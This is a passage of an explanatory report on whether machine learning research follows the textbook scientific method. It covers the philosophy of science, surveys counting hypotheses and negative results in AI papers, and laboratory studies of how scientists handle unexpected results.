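# Does machine learning research follow the textbook scientific method?

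## The textbook method and the three questions it raises

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most machine learning research is experimental. Researchers build a system, run it and measure how well it performs. Schools teach that experimental science follows a fixed sequence, in which a scientist states a hypothesis, runs an experiment to test it, records the observations and arrives at a theory. In this report, "textbook method" means that sequence as a description of how research proceeds. In much machine learning research, people instead try many variants, keep what works, and explain it afterwards or not at all.

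The list of steps varies between classrooms. Stony Brook University's *Scientific Method Outdated* gives a common version with six steps: observation, question, hypothesis, experiment, analysis and conclusion. This version appears on school posters and in the opening pages of college textbooks.

*Madness in the method* (Crease, 2020), a review of a book by the historian Henry Cowles, follows Cowles in tracing the modern form of the sequence only as far back as 1910, when the American philosopher John Dewey published *How We Think*. Dewey listed five steps: feeling a difficulty, defining it, suggesting a solution, reasoning out what the solution would imply, and making the observations that lead a person to accept or reject it. He was describing how people think in general, but textbook authors turned his description into a set of rules peculiar to science. Cowles, writing in Rorotoko's *The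 Scientific Method* (2021), adds that no single list can define science, because it will either leave out some real sciences or let in activities that nobody considers scientific.

People have criticized the textbook steps for nearly as long as the steps have existed. *Epistemology for the Masses* (Rudolph, 2005), a history of the method in American schools, opens with a 1945 Harvard report that rejected the tabular sequence: "nothing is further from the procedure of the scientist". James Conant, the Harvard president who directed that report, repeated the criticism in a 1951 book. So if machine learning departs from the textbook method, that alone does not set it apart from physics or biology, and a more detailed comparison is needed.

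### One small question, done by the book

Suppose a researcher asks whether a higher learning rate would help a particular model. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training is the process that sets them: the program works through examples, computes a measure of its prediction error called the loss, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version the update to a parameter *w* is

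w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is how steeply the loss rises as w rises, and η is the learning rate. With a very small η, training crawls. With a very large one, each step overshoots and the loss may climb. Training does not set η. The researcher chooses it beforehand, which makes it a hyperparameter, as is the number of passes through the data.

The hypothesis might be that doubling the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.002 will raise the model's score. To test it, the researcher needs a baseline, the existing method that a new one must outperform. The natural choice is the same model trained at the old rate. The researcher also needs a benchmark, a fixed task and dataset with a score.

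The next step is to observe the scores, but these vary between runs with identical settings because training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order. This variation is called seed noise, after the number (the "seed") that starts the random number generator. In an invented example, five runs at the old rate score 70.6, 70.9, 71.2, 71.4 and 71.9, and five at the new rate score 71.1, 71.3, 71.8, 72.0 and 72.3. The averages are 71.2 and 71.7, a gain of half a point. With only one run at each rate, a researcher could have seen anything from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 1.7. Even with all ten runs, the gain is only about 1.6 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2.3 for that many runs, so the new rate may be better but the runs don't establish that it is.

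A second complication would arise if the researcher had also added a warm-up, a period at the start in which the rate climbs gradually from near zero. The half point might then be due to the warm-up. An ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component to see what it contributes, would here mean putting the old rate back and leaving the warm-up in. A University of St Andrews teaching slide, *Exploratory Data Analysis*, gives the rule as "Don't change two things at once" and illustrates it with a real mistake, in which someone changed an algorithm and its heuristic together and credited the algorithm with the heuristic's effect. The full remedy is to run all four combinations of old and new. With ten components there are 1,024 combinations, which is why people rarely do it.

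The textbook method ends with a theory, but this experiment could yield at most something like "the model was training too slowly at the old rate", and even that goes beyond the scores. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, allows for such cases, pointing out that one can test a statement like "all swans are white" without any theory behind it. Gundersen lays out the scientific method as ten steps and fits a well-known image-recognition experiment to them, with the hypothesis that a brain-inspired network could compete with people on vision benchmarks. Gundersen also concedes that computer scientists often alternate between writing the plan and running the experiment, adjusting each to the other, and that this may amount to fitting the hypothesis to the result.

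### Order, argument and standard

Someone who says that science follows the textbook method may be making any of three claims. The first is that researchers work in the textbook order, stating a hypothesis, then running an experiment, then observing, then theorising. The second is that the finished argument for a result consists of a hypothesis, a prediction drawn from it and a test of that prediction, however the work was done. The third is that a result deserves belief to the extent that someone fixed the hypothesis first and then put that hypothesis to a test it could have failed.

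The learning-rate question shows how easily the three questions can have different answers. On Monday a researcher tries ten rates to see what happens, and 0.002 does best. On Tuesday the researcher thinks of a reason why it should. On Wednesday they write down a prediction and run new trials, which confirm it. The week's work did not follow the textbook order, yet Wednesday's result has the textbook form and meets the textbook standard. If the researcher had skipped Wednesday's trials and written up Monday's runs as a test of Tuesday's idea, the paper would have had the same form but failed the standard, and a reader could not have told from the paper.

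Each claim needs different evidence. Published papers are good evidence of how researchers argue, because they contain the arguments, but poor evidence of the order in which the work was done. In *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), the historian of science Friedrich Steinle explains that scientists write papers to present results systematically, from a point of view they reached only by doing the research, and often with concepts they did not have when they began. He does not accuse them of falsifying anything, but for the actual course of the work he turns to laboratory records, sketches and loose notes. The claim about the standard needs an argument about what makes a result trustworthy. A survey of habits cannot settle it, because everyone in a field might do something that makes its results unreliable.

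### Popper and Medawar: having an idea and testing it

Karl Popper centred his philosophy of science on testing hypotheses but declined to describe how scientists arrive at them. Popper (1959), in *The Problem of Induction*, an extract from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, starts from the old problem that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white. A principle that justified this inference would itself be a universal statement, so supporting it from experience would require another inference of the same kind, and so on without end. Popper concluded that science can do without induction. In his account, scientists propose a hypothesis, however they arrived at it, and combine it with statements they already accept to deduce predictions, preferably ones that the current theory contradicts. A failed prediction falsifies the hypothesis. The hypothesis survives for the time being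 if its predictions succeed, but no number of successes establishes it as true or even probable.

In practice, a prediction can depend heavily on the "other statements". For the learning rate, they include the assumptions that the code has no bug and that both sets of runs used the same data. The prediction might fail because either assumption is false, a possibility that Popper's short account of the procedure leaves aside.

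Popper anticipated the objection that a logic of science should reconstruct the steps that led the scientist to the discovery. He answered that how an idea comes to someone is a question for psychology, and that no logical method of having ideas exists. One can reconstruct the tests that follow, but even this yields only "a logical skeleton of the procedure of testing" and does not describe events as they happened. This is a good reply to the charge that his method misdescribes discovery, because he had not offered a description. But it gives up nearly all of the claim about order, so nobody who teaches the steps as a recipe for finding things out can appeal to him. He keeps only the claim that a hypothesis can face a test "only after it has been advanced".

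Peter Medawar, a Nobel laureate in medicine, applied the same distinction to scientific writing. In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because it misrepresents the thinking behind the work, even if its facts are true. Biologists conventionally present their results as neutral information, then pretend to wonder in the discussion whether the results mean anything. Medawar blamed John Stuart Mill's belief that general truths grow out of observation free of preconceptions. He objected that every inquiry starts with an expectation, which determines what the scientist bothers to look at, and that discovering a generalisation is a separate act from proving it. He wanted papers to put the discussion first.

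Medawar thought that scientists had a hypothesis early and hid it when they wrote the paper. The modern worry about HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known, and presenting the hypothesis as if it came first) is that they had no hypothesis early and added one later. Both are complaints that scientists misreport the order of their work, but Medawar thought the textbook sequence was roughly right about the work and the paper's layout was wrong, which is a problem for anyone who cites him against the textbook method.

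### Peirce, Kuhn and Steinle: what comes before the hypothesis

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that logic had something to contribute at the point where Popper later handed over to psychology. In Peirce's *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), inquiry begins with people who already expect something. If events meet the expectation, they learn nothing new. If events surprise them, they want an explanation, and the reasoning by which they set one up is what he called abduction. Peirce, in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, gave it a form, which in light paraphrase goes:

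- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- But if A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The conclusion is deliberately weak. Suppose a researcher doubles the learning rate and expects this to wreck the run, but it halves the training time. That result would be no surprise if the old rate had been far too low for this model, so the researcher has reason to suspect that it was, but hasn't yet shown it. The researcher then has to deduce what else would follow if the suspicion were right, and check those consequences with further experiments.

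This may not be a logic of discovery at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reports Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that the hypothesis A already appears in the second line, so the inference cannot be where A came from. Peirce himself said much the same. Abduction could instead be a filter that selects which of people's existing ideas deserve a test. Frankfurt doubted that too, since endlessly many hypotheses could account for a given fact. The encyclopedia replies that explaining a fact satisfactorily is harder than merely accounting for it, so only a handful of hypotheses may pass the filter. The filter reading is easier to defend, and it does not challenge Popper's point that nobody has a procedure for producing the hypotheses.

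Machine learning offers clear examples of the pattern. Gal (2015), in *The Science of Deep Learning*, complained that people in the field found their tools by trial and error and often did not know why the tools worked. Gal proposed treating each unexplained success as a natural phenomenon in need of a hypothesis. The example was dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from merely memorising its examples. Dropout already worked when Gal and colleagues used probability theory to explain why. From this hypothesis they predicted that a certain procedure would reveal how uncertain a model was, and then they tested the prediction.

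Gal also distinguished refuting a hypothesis from finding that a technique fails. Researchers had recently found that batch normalisation, another popular training technique, breaks down in some networks. But nobody had a hypothesis about why it worked, so this negative result left nothing to revise. By this measure, a field could record thousands of failed variants without refuting a hypothesis.

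Thomas Kuhn described Peirce's surprise on a larger scale in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that ordinary research does not aim at novelty, and that discovery begins when scientists notice something that violates the expectations set by their shared framework. They then explore the anomaly until they have adjusted the theory so that the anomaly is what they would expect. Wilhelm Roentgen, for example, was studying cathode rays when he noticed a glowing screen that should have been dark. He spent seven hectic weeks finding the cause before he announced X-rays. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow but discovered nothing. Kuhn added that the impersonal style of scientific reports hides how common such accidents are.

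Kuhn's other example, the discovery of oxygen, shows how a standard test can hide something new. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested their new gas by mixing it with a set proportion of nitric oxide and measuring what remained. The remainder was close to that of ordinary air, so they took the gas for a form of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley used four times as much nitric oxide, and almost nothing remained. The standard test had missed the difference because it was designed around gases people already knew. A benchmark is also a standard test, and researchers who look only at its score could miss a difference in the same way. Kuhn did not conclude that science should drop such tests, because without them there would be no firm expectations to violate.

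Peirce and Kuhn both start from an expectation that fails, but Steinle studies research in which people hardly know what to expect. Steinle (1997) named this exploratory experimentation in *Entering New Fields*, and his later book covers the main case in detail. In July 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted announced that an electric current moves a compass needle. Others repeated the experiment easily but could barely describe what they saw, because the effect did not fit the language of attraction and repulsion. Describing a battery, a wire and a needle could take half a page. In the following weeks, André-Marie Ampère experimented without a clearly defined research programme and formed the concepts on which he built his theory. Michael Faraday did much the same in London a year later, at greater length, and arrived at quite different concepts.

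Steinle insists that such work is systematic, and that many kinds of experiment fall between testing a theory and fumbling with the apparatus. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, identifies four features in Steinle's account. The experimenter varies the parameters systematically, looks for if-then regularities, revises concepts that do not fit, and tries to reduce the set-up to what the effect requires. A researcher who trains one design at ten learning rates and three sizes, and notes how the best rate changes with size, does the first two. Schiaffonati (2015) argues that, for computing in general, the traditional idea of a controlled experiment needs to be revised to include exploratory experiments.

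This conflicts less than it seems to with Medawar's view that every inquiry starts with an expectation. Elliott observes that even in Steinle's classic cases, the experimenters sometimes knew quite well what phenomenon they were looking for, such as a current from a moving magnet, but did not know the rules that governed when it would appear. Someone who tries ten learning rates likewise expects the rate to matter, and that expectation guides the choice of what to vary, as Medawar says it must. But the expectation is too vague for any likely outcome to refute, so the textbook's first step has not yet happened.

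### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Exploratory research, broadly defined, looks for patterns and produces hypotheses without fixing a prediction beforehand. In confirmatory research, the researcher fixes a hypothesis and an analysis plan before seeing the data, then uses the plan to test the hypothesis. A project can contain plenty of each. Gundersen treats exploratory studies as input to the scientific method, the stage at which people form the beliefs they later test.

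Forming a hypothesis and testing it need different data. Suppose that ten learning rates are equally good. Seed noise will still put one of them on top, say 0.002. If the researcher then hypothesizes that 0.002 is the best rate and checks this against the same scores, the hypothesis will pass. Whichever rate had come out on top would also have passed, so the check gives no reason to believe the hypothesis. A test on new runs with new seeds can fail, and if the ten rates are equally good, 0.002 usually won't come first again. If it does, the researcher has ruled out only luck with the seeds. The rate might still suit the particular questions in that benchmark, and finding out takes new questions.

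Machine learning researchers commonly apply this reasoning by dividing their data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing hyperparameters, and a test set for evaluating the final choice. The division protects the result only if nobody chooses hyperparameters again after seeing the test score.

The objection applies to data that shaped the hypothesis, however old or new the data is. By 1915, astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the excess that year, which counted heavily in its favour because the theory had no adjustable number that he could have tuned to fit the drift. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, can tune a learning rate to fit their data.

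You also can't tell whether an experiment is exploratory or tests a hypothesis by looking only at the runs. In *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, Beauchemin and Staley compare different searches for new physics at the Large Hadron Collider and argue that an experiment is exploratory because of its aims and context, not any intrinsic feature. Ten training runs at ten learning rates might be exploratory, or they might test a formula, written down the week before, that predicts the best rate. The computer would carry out the same operations in both cases, so to tell them apart you have to know what the researcher had committed to before the runs began.

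## What published papers state: counts of hypotheses, predictions and negative results

Readers can usually judge what a researcher had committed to beforehand only from the published paper. Several researchers have counted how many AI papers in large samples contain a hypothesis, a prediction or a negative result. These counts are mainly evidence of how researchers argue, and much weaker evidence of the order in which they worked.

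### Two surveys by hand

For *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen read 150 of the 160 papers from AAAI-90, a large American conference in 1990. He left out ten that he did not understand or could not fit into his scheme. Machine learning was then one of many branches of AI. He found hypotheses or predictions in 25 of the papers he read (17%). Eight papers reported something unexpected, and four reported that something their authors expected to work had not.

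The figure of 25 depends on what Cohen accepted as a hypothesis. He wanted a sign that the researcher had some reason to run the experiment besides showing that a program worked. He accepted, for example, the prediction that adding shortcut rules to a reasoning program would do exponentially more damage as its basic rules grew less linear. He did not count an experiment whose only goal was to make a robot called Genghis learn to walk forward. He also excluded proofs about how slowly an algorithm runs in the worst case, which were very common that year. Such proofs are predictions of a sort, but they don't show how the algorithm will behave on ordinary problems.

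Cohen attributed the shortage to people building systems without a model of how they should behave, which left them with no expectations to violate. Of the 149 papers he could classify, 104 dealt with formal models and algorithms, 37 described whole systems, and eight did both. He counted a hypothesis, a follow-up that probed a result, or a surprising or negative finding as a sign of an expectation. He found at least one such sign in 22% of the model papers, 11% of the system papers and five of the eight that combined the two. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but a single reader had classified all the papers, and Cohen admitted that nobody had checked whether a second reader would agree.

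Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, surveyed 400 papers, 100 from each of two AAAI and two IJCAI conferences held between 2013 and 2016. They picked all but 50 of the papers at random. 325 of the papers were experimental and the rest were theoretical.

Their rule was stricter than Cohen's. They counted a hypothesis only if the authors mentioned it explicitly. They conceded that this was debatable, but a clear rule let them read more papers and left less to the reader's judgement. They also thought that authors should state plainly which hypothesis they are testing. In their own paper they stated two hypotheses about how well AI researchers document their work, with a prediction for each.

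The counts appear in the supplement to a later paper, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* by Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026). Of the 400 papers, 17 contained a hypothesis (4%), four a prediction (1%) and 20 a research question (5%). Authors spelled out their contributions far more often, in 187 papers. The main outcome was positive in 377 papers (94%) and negative in 23.

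The drop from Cohen's 17% to 4% doesn't show that hypotheses became rarer. Cohen judged what the researchers were doing, whatever words they used, and would have counted some papers that Gundersen and Kjensmo did not.

### Why the largest survey has no figure for hypotheses

Coakley and colleagues used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, a decade in which machine learning came to dominate the field. They dropped the question about hypotheses because the 400 hand-coded papers they used to check the model contained too few hypotheses. The study therefore doesn't show whether hypotheses became more or less common over the decade.

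The team required at least 25 examples of each answer, but only 17 of the 400 papers had a hypothesis. With so few, accuracy is a useless measure. A program that always answered "no hypothesis" would be right for 383 papers, or 96%, without finding one. The language model was right 94% of the time. The team therefore also used the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that the model finds with the share of its finds that are real. They wanted at least 75%, but the model scored 54% for hypotheses and 15% for predictions.

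These scores also give some reason to doubt the hand count. They imply that the model marked roughly 35 papers as containing a hypothesis, about 20 of which the human readers had not marked, and nearly 40 as containing a prediction, against the readers' four. Its instructions were to accept phrases such as "we expect that", which a human skimming for predictions could easily miss. The scores don't show whether the model or the readers were right about any given paper. Even if the model was always right, fewer than one paper in ten contained an explicit hypothesis.

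The survey gives good evidence that authors changed other habits (the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%), but none about whether they state more hypotheses than they used to. A search found no count of hypotheses covering papers from 2025 or 2026. The nearest thing is a remark in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) that explicit hypotheses are "rather uncommon" in experimental AI studies, which generally give research questions and findings instead.

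Two other recent figures bear only indirectly on how often machine learning papers state or test hypotheses. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (*Thousands of scientists*, 2026) excludes every paper on arXiv, the server where machine learning researchers post much of their work, partly because 73% of the papers there fall outside the hypothesis-testing tradition. But that figure also covers arXiv's many mathematics and physics papers. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) sorts machine learning conference papers by the type of idea behind them, and classifies 56% of those from one conference, ICML, as questioning an assumption and replacing it. Authors who do this presumably expect the replacement to have some effect, but the category doesn't record whether they stated or tested that expectation.

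### How other sciences compare

Whether four per cent is low depends on how often scientists in other fields state their hypotheses. Neuroscience offers the most useful comparison, because Alger (2020), in *Scientific Hypothesis-Testing Strengthens Neuroscience Research*, counted unstated hypotheses as well as stated ones. He examined all 52 research articles in three issues of a leading journal and found that 19 tested a hypothesis explicitly and another 20 did so implicitly. He counted an article as implicitly testing a hypothesis if its authors assumed a specific explanation for something, tested predictions that followed from it, and drew a conclusion about whether the explanation was likely to be right.

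*When are hypotheses useful in ecology and evolution?* gives a count of papers in those fields with hypotheses about mechanisms (how an effect comes about). *Theory, the Final Frontier?* reports the share of psychology articles that refer to any hypothesis.

| Survey | Papers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 150 in AI, 1990 | A hypothesis or prediction beyond "it works" | 17% |
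| Gundersen and Kjensmo | 400 in AI, 2013–2016 | Explicit mention of a hypothesis | 4% |
| Alger | 52 in neuroscience, 2018 | Explicit test of a hypothesis | 37% |
| Alger | The same 52 | Explicit or implicit test | 75% |
| *When are hypotheses useful in ecology and evolution?* | 268 in ecology and evolution, 1991–2015 | A hypothesis about a mechanism | 26% |
| *Theory, the Final Frontier?* | About 1,350 research articles in psychology | Any reference to a hypothesis | 15% |

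The counting rules differ too much to rank the fields. Psychologists learn hypothesis testing as students, so the 15% figure for psychology suggests that searching for references misses a lot. The neuroscience figure may be too high, since Alger classified the papers alone and drew them from one journal. Still, every explicit count from another science is several times higher than the one for AI. None is close to 100%, so the textbook form of argument is far from universal in those sciences too.

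In *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli (2010) sampled 2,434 papers from 20 disciplines and found that 84% reported full or partial support for the hypothesis they tested. The share ranged from 70% in space science to 92% in psychology and psychiatry. The odds of a positive result in computer science were about twice those in space science, which implies a share of about 83%, but the sample was small enough that the difference could be chance. According to *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, Fanelli later coded 4,656 papers and found that the positive share rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007.

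The 94% for AI is higher than nearly all of these figures, but "positive" means different things in the two cases. Fanelli included only papers whose authors declared that they had tested a hypothesis, so a positive result meant that the hypothesis was supported. Gundersen and Kjensmo coded every paper, and most of those papers stated no hypothesis. An AI paper could be positive simply because the new method worked, so a high rate of positive AI papers doesn't show the same bias as a high rate of supported hypotheses.

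### The unstated hypothesis that a method beats the baseline

Many machine learning researchers would answer that these counts miss hypotheses that nobody writes down because everyone in the field understands them. When someone proposes a method, the hypothesis is that it will do better than the existing one, and running both on a benchmark is the experiment. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* (2025) takes this view when it uses a language model to extract hypotheses from abstracts. One of its sample hypotheses from computer science is that a method will be more efficient and accurate than existing algorithms. If such claims count as hypotheses, nearly every methods paper has one, and the 4% measures only how authors phrase things.

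Cohen did not count the bare claim that a technique works as a hypothesis, even where the authors called it one. Almost all of the 150 papers he surveyed made this claim, explicitly or implicitly. He argued that getting a program to do something tests nothing, because nobody had said it was impossible and a determined programmer can get a system to do almost anything.

This argument is good against "my system can do this" but weaker against "my method beats the baseline", because a researcher can run both methods and find that the new one does worse. A comparison with a baseline is a test in that respect, so the objection is partly right on this point. Cohen nevertheless classified papers that aimed to show one technique was better than another under "performance", not "hypotheses".

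Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, screened 679 papers from the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. They kept the 121 that proposed new methods for learning to predict from labelled examples in tables. All but one of these included an experiment on real data. In 55%, the authors compared their method with a recognised state-of-the-art baseline, and most of the rest used a reasonable alternative.

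Very few papers checked whether luck could explain the difference. Of the 120 papers, 32% included confidence intervals, which indicate how far a score might move by chance, but none of those explained how the intervals were calculated. Only four papers (3%) included a formal statistical comparison between the new method and a baseline. Without either, a reader cannot tell whether a small gain, like the half point in the learning-rate example, is more than luck.

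A formal test adds little when a gain is many times larger than the seed noise, so the 3% figure somewhat overstates the problem. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often about which baselines were state of the art. But if the hypothesis behind these papers is "this method beats the baseline", researchers mostly tested it without finding out whether the result was distinguishable from noise. The problem predates 2017. Király and colleagues cite an earlier review of papers from 1999 to 2003, in which between 4% and 16% used the t-test, the most common formal test.

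Alger distinguishes a statistical hypothesis, such as "these two averages do not differ", from a scientific one, which offers an explanation that can turn out to be wrong. Comparing a method with a baseline tests only the first kind, even when the statistics are done properly. If the method loses, a technique has failed, but by Gal's distinction the result does not refute an idea about how learning works.

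### Hypotheses about why a method works

The objection is stronger if the unstated hypothesis is about why the method should outperform others. People seldom design methods at random. They may think that existing networks fail because of a particular flaw, and build something to remove it. If they are right, the new method should help most where the flaw is worst, and taking out the part that removes the flaw should undo the gain. An ablation can therefore test an explanation, even in a paper that never contains the word "hypothesis".

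In one of Cohen's examples from 1990, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni wanted to know why PRODIGY/EBL, a program that learned from explanations of its own solutions, did so well. He suspected the reason was a structural feature of the test problems that allowed explanations that did not loop back on themselves. When he altered a standard puzzle to remove that feature, the program did worse. He then wrote a second program that only exploited the feature, and it matched PRODIGY/EBL on the original problems. Either result could have gone the other way, which would have counted against his explanation. Etzioni was explaining a success that already existed, so his work also fits Peirce's pattern of abduction.

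Nobody seems to have applied Alger's rule to a large sample of machine learning papers, so the number of such cases is unknown. In his neuroscience sample, counting only explicit tests would have missed about half of the papers that tested a hypothesis. If the AI count of 4% missed the same proportion, the true figure is around 9%. For AI to reach the 75% of the neuroscience sample, the explicit count would have to miss more than nine in ten such papers. That isn't impossible, because conference papers are short and readers in the field can infer much that is left unstated. But Cohen read for content and found only 17%, although AI was a rather different subject then.

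Snelleman and colleagues wanted software that could repeat experiments automatically, so they needed to know which hypothesis each experiment was meant to support. Since papers rarely state one, they had a language model write hypotheses for 20 published papers, including several of their own, and asked each paper's first author to correct the wording. The first authors changed 19 of the 29 hypotheses, usually only slightly, with an average correction of 43 characters, or 15% of the text. They rated most of the hypotheses favourably. In six cases they added hypotheses that the model had missed, and one study turned out to have nine hypotheses.

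This is decent evidence that a hypothesis of some sort can be recovered from most AI experiments, but not that the researchers were testing it at the time. Snelleman and colleagues call the hypotheses post-hoc because the model had read the results before it wrote them. Any finding can become a hypothesis if someone rewrites it in the future tense. The extraction instructions in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* even let the model use the findings if an abstract has no hypothesis. An author who agrees that "smaller batches improve accuracy" is a fair statement of the paper's hypothesis may have believed it before running the experiments or learned it from the results.

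### What the counts leave out

The same uncertainty affects stated hypotheses. Some of the 17 papers with an explicit hypothesis may be cases of HARKing, and some of the other 383 may be by researchers who worked in the textbook order and cut the hypothesis to save space. Medawar's complaint about scientific papers applies to both groups. Gundersen and Kjensmo studied documentation, for which the paper's text is the right evidence, and did not try to reconstruct how the researchers had worked.

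The counts of negative results are also limited because they count papers rather than experiments. A team that tries fifty variants and publishes the one that works adds one positive paper and no negative ones. Authors sometimes mention their failures. One of Cohen's four negative results was a short list of search methods that had not helped to solve a puzzle, which the author thought "probably worthwhile to report". Most authors leave such lists out, and a project in which nothing worked may never become a paper. The 23 negative papers out of 400 therefore don't show how often machine learning experiments fail. Finding that out requires watching researchers at work or reading the records they kept during it.

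## How researchers work from day to day: laboratory observation and first-hand accounts

Published papers seldom record what researchers expected on the day of an experiment, but an observer in the laboratory can. In 1991 the psychologist Kevin Dunbar began a year of fieldwork in four leading biology laboratories at an American university. He picked projects that were just starting, so neither he nor the scientists knew which would succeed. As Dunbar explains in *How scientists think*, he interviewed each scientist about their hypotheses and plans before the laboratory's weekly meeting, recorded the meeting, and interviewed the scientist again afterwards. He relied mainly on the meetings, where scientists reasoned aloud and colleagues questioned their interpretations, so he could record the reasoning as it happened.

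### Unexpected results in biology laboratories

*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), co-written by Dunbar, analysed twelve of the meetings, four from each of three laboratories. The scientists discussed 165 experiments, which had produced 417 results.

| What happened | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The result contradicted the scientists' prediction | 223 | 53% of all results |
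| They first blamed the method | 196 | 88% of the contradictions |
| They first offered a theoretical explanation | 27 | 12% of the contradictions |
| They followed the result up | 154 | 69% of the contradictions |
| The result recurred | 84 | 55% of those followed up |
| They then offered a theoretical explanation | 51 | 61% of those that recurred |
| They still blamed the method | 33 | 39% of those that recurred |

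When the scientists blamed the method, they suspected, for example, that someone had incubated a sample at the wrong temperature. They told Dunbar they blamed the method because they knew how often experiments go wrong. They then ran the experiment again, sometimes with a changed method, or looked for the same result in the control conditions of other experiments. Most reconsidered their theory only when the surprising result appeared again.

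So a failed prediction hardly ever refuted a hypothesis at first. The scientists kept the hypothesis and doubted that the experiment had worked, until that became hard to doubt. In Popper's terms, they rejected one of the "other statements" behind the prediction. School versions of the method have no step for this, although it took up much of the meetings. When a result matched the prediction, the biologists usually went straight to the next planned experiment, so a mistake that happened to produce the predicted result was more likely to survive.

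Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker had earlier coded four meetings of the largest laboratory and formed a different impression: the scientists made little attempt to explain unexpected results away. Of ten results that contradicted a hypothesis, eight led to new hypotheses. The two samples probably don't overlap, since this laboratory had 22 postdoctoral researchers and the three laboratories in the later study had three or four each. The studies also used different measures. A scientist who suggests that "the incubator was too warm" is proposing a hypothesis that can be checked, and isn't necessarily ignoring the result.

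The earlier count also has a category that the later one lacks, for experiments run without a prediction. Of the 70 experimental conditions reported at these meetings, 22 gave expected results, 18 gave unexpected ones, and the other 30 (43%) were run just to see what would happen. The scientists skipped the textbook's first step in those 30 cases, even though they had international reputations and worked in a mature experimental field.

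The group had 176 interactions about the 18 unexpected results and only 23 about the 22 expected ones. Scientists did ignore some unexpected results, but mainly early in a project and when the result cast doubt on only a minor assumption made to get the experiment working. They paid attention to early results that cast doubt on a central assumption of the field, and to nearly any unexpected result late in a project. Dunbar and Klahr (2012), in *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning*, add that the biologists built many conditions and controls into their experiments, which let them tell where in the chain of causes an odd result had arisen. Ablations can serve the same purpose in machine learning.

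Fugelsang and colleagues tested whether people without scientific training reason in a similar way. They gave 32 volunteers a theory about whether a red pill could improve mood, then showed them 40 trials one at a time and asked after every ten how likely it was that the pill caused happiness. When the theory implied no effect, the volunteers at first gave too little weight to data showing a strong effect, but by the fortieth trial this bias was no longer statistically detectable. They also gave up belief in an effect they had expected more readily than they accepted an effect they had not expected.

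### Searching for hypotheses and searching for experiments

The meetings Dunbar studied show how scientists respond to a surprise, but they reveal less about where the next hypothesis comes from. Dunbar and his colleague David Klahr had used a puzzle to study that question. They first published the work in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988). *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) describes it alongside a later study of children.

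In one experiment, 20 undergraduates learned to program a toy robot tank, then tried to find out what one unexplained key, RPT, did with the number N typed after it. The key makes the robot repeat the last N instructions once. Nobody guessed this at first, and 17 of the 20 assumed that N was the number of repetitions, as it would be for most of the other keys. Nineteen found the answer, taking an average of about 20 minutes and about 18 programs.

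The students could not have learned much from many of the programs they tried. For example, given "forward 1, RPT 1", the robot goes forward twice, which fits the correct rule but also fits "repeat the whole program" and "repeat the last step". A more useful program is "forward 1, fire, turn right, RPT 2". The robot carries out the three steps, then fires and turns right again. Of the eight hypotheses that more than one student proposed, only the correct one predicts that. Klahr and Dunbar concluded that a scientist searches among possible hypotheses and possible experiments at the same time, and that a find in either search can redirect the other.

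Seven students, called Theorists, worked roughly as the textbook describes. They stated a hypothesis, tested it and replaced it when it failed. Eventually they saw that no fixed unit of repetition could fit the results, and from that they worked out what N must do. The other 13, called Experimenters, began in the same way but ran out of ideas. They then ran about six experiments on average without stating a hypothesis, varying N and the length of the program, until they tried a program like the three-step one above and inferred the rule from the robot's behaviour. Across all the students, 28% of experiments had no stated hypothesis.

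In a second study, ten students had to list every hypothesis they could think of before they tried the key. Five thought of the correct rule, and the other five found it only through an informative experiment. All ten solved the puzzle with about six experiments each, a third of the number in the first study, which suggests that listing hypotheses helps even if the right one isn't on the list. When 22 children aged 8 to 11 tried the original puzzle, 14 said they were certain they had the answer, but only two did.

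The students' puzzle differed greatly from research. It had one known answer, they got a reply within seconds, and they did not have to decide what to measure. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) added two more searches to the model, one for ways to represent the data and one for kinds of experiment. The search for a representation matters in machine learning.

### What machine learning researchers say they do

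Most of the detailed accounts of daily work in machine learning come from the people who do it, and many of those people work on interpretability, the attempt to find out what goes on inside trained networks. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than twenty papers, divides a project into three stages once someone has chosen a problem:

- **Exploration.** The researcher tries many quick experiments, plots the results in different ways and follows up whatever looks odd. The aim is to gain information.
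- **Understanding.** This begins when the researcher has a hypothesis specific enough to write down and some idea of what would count for or against it.
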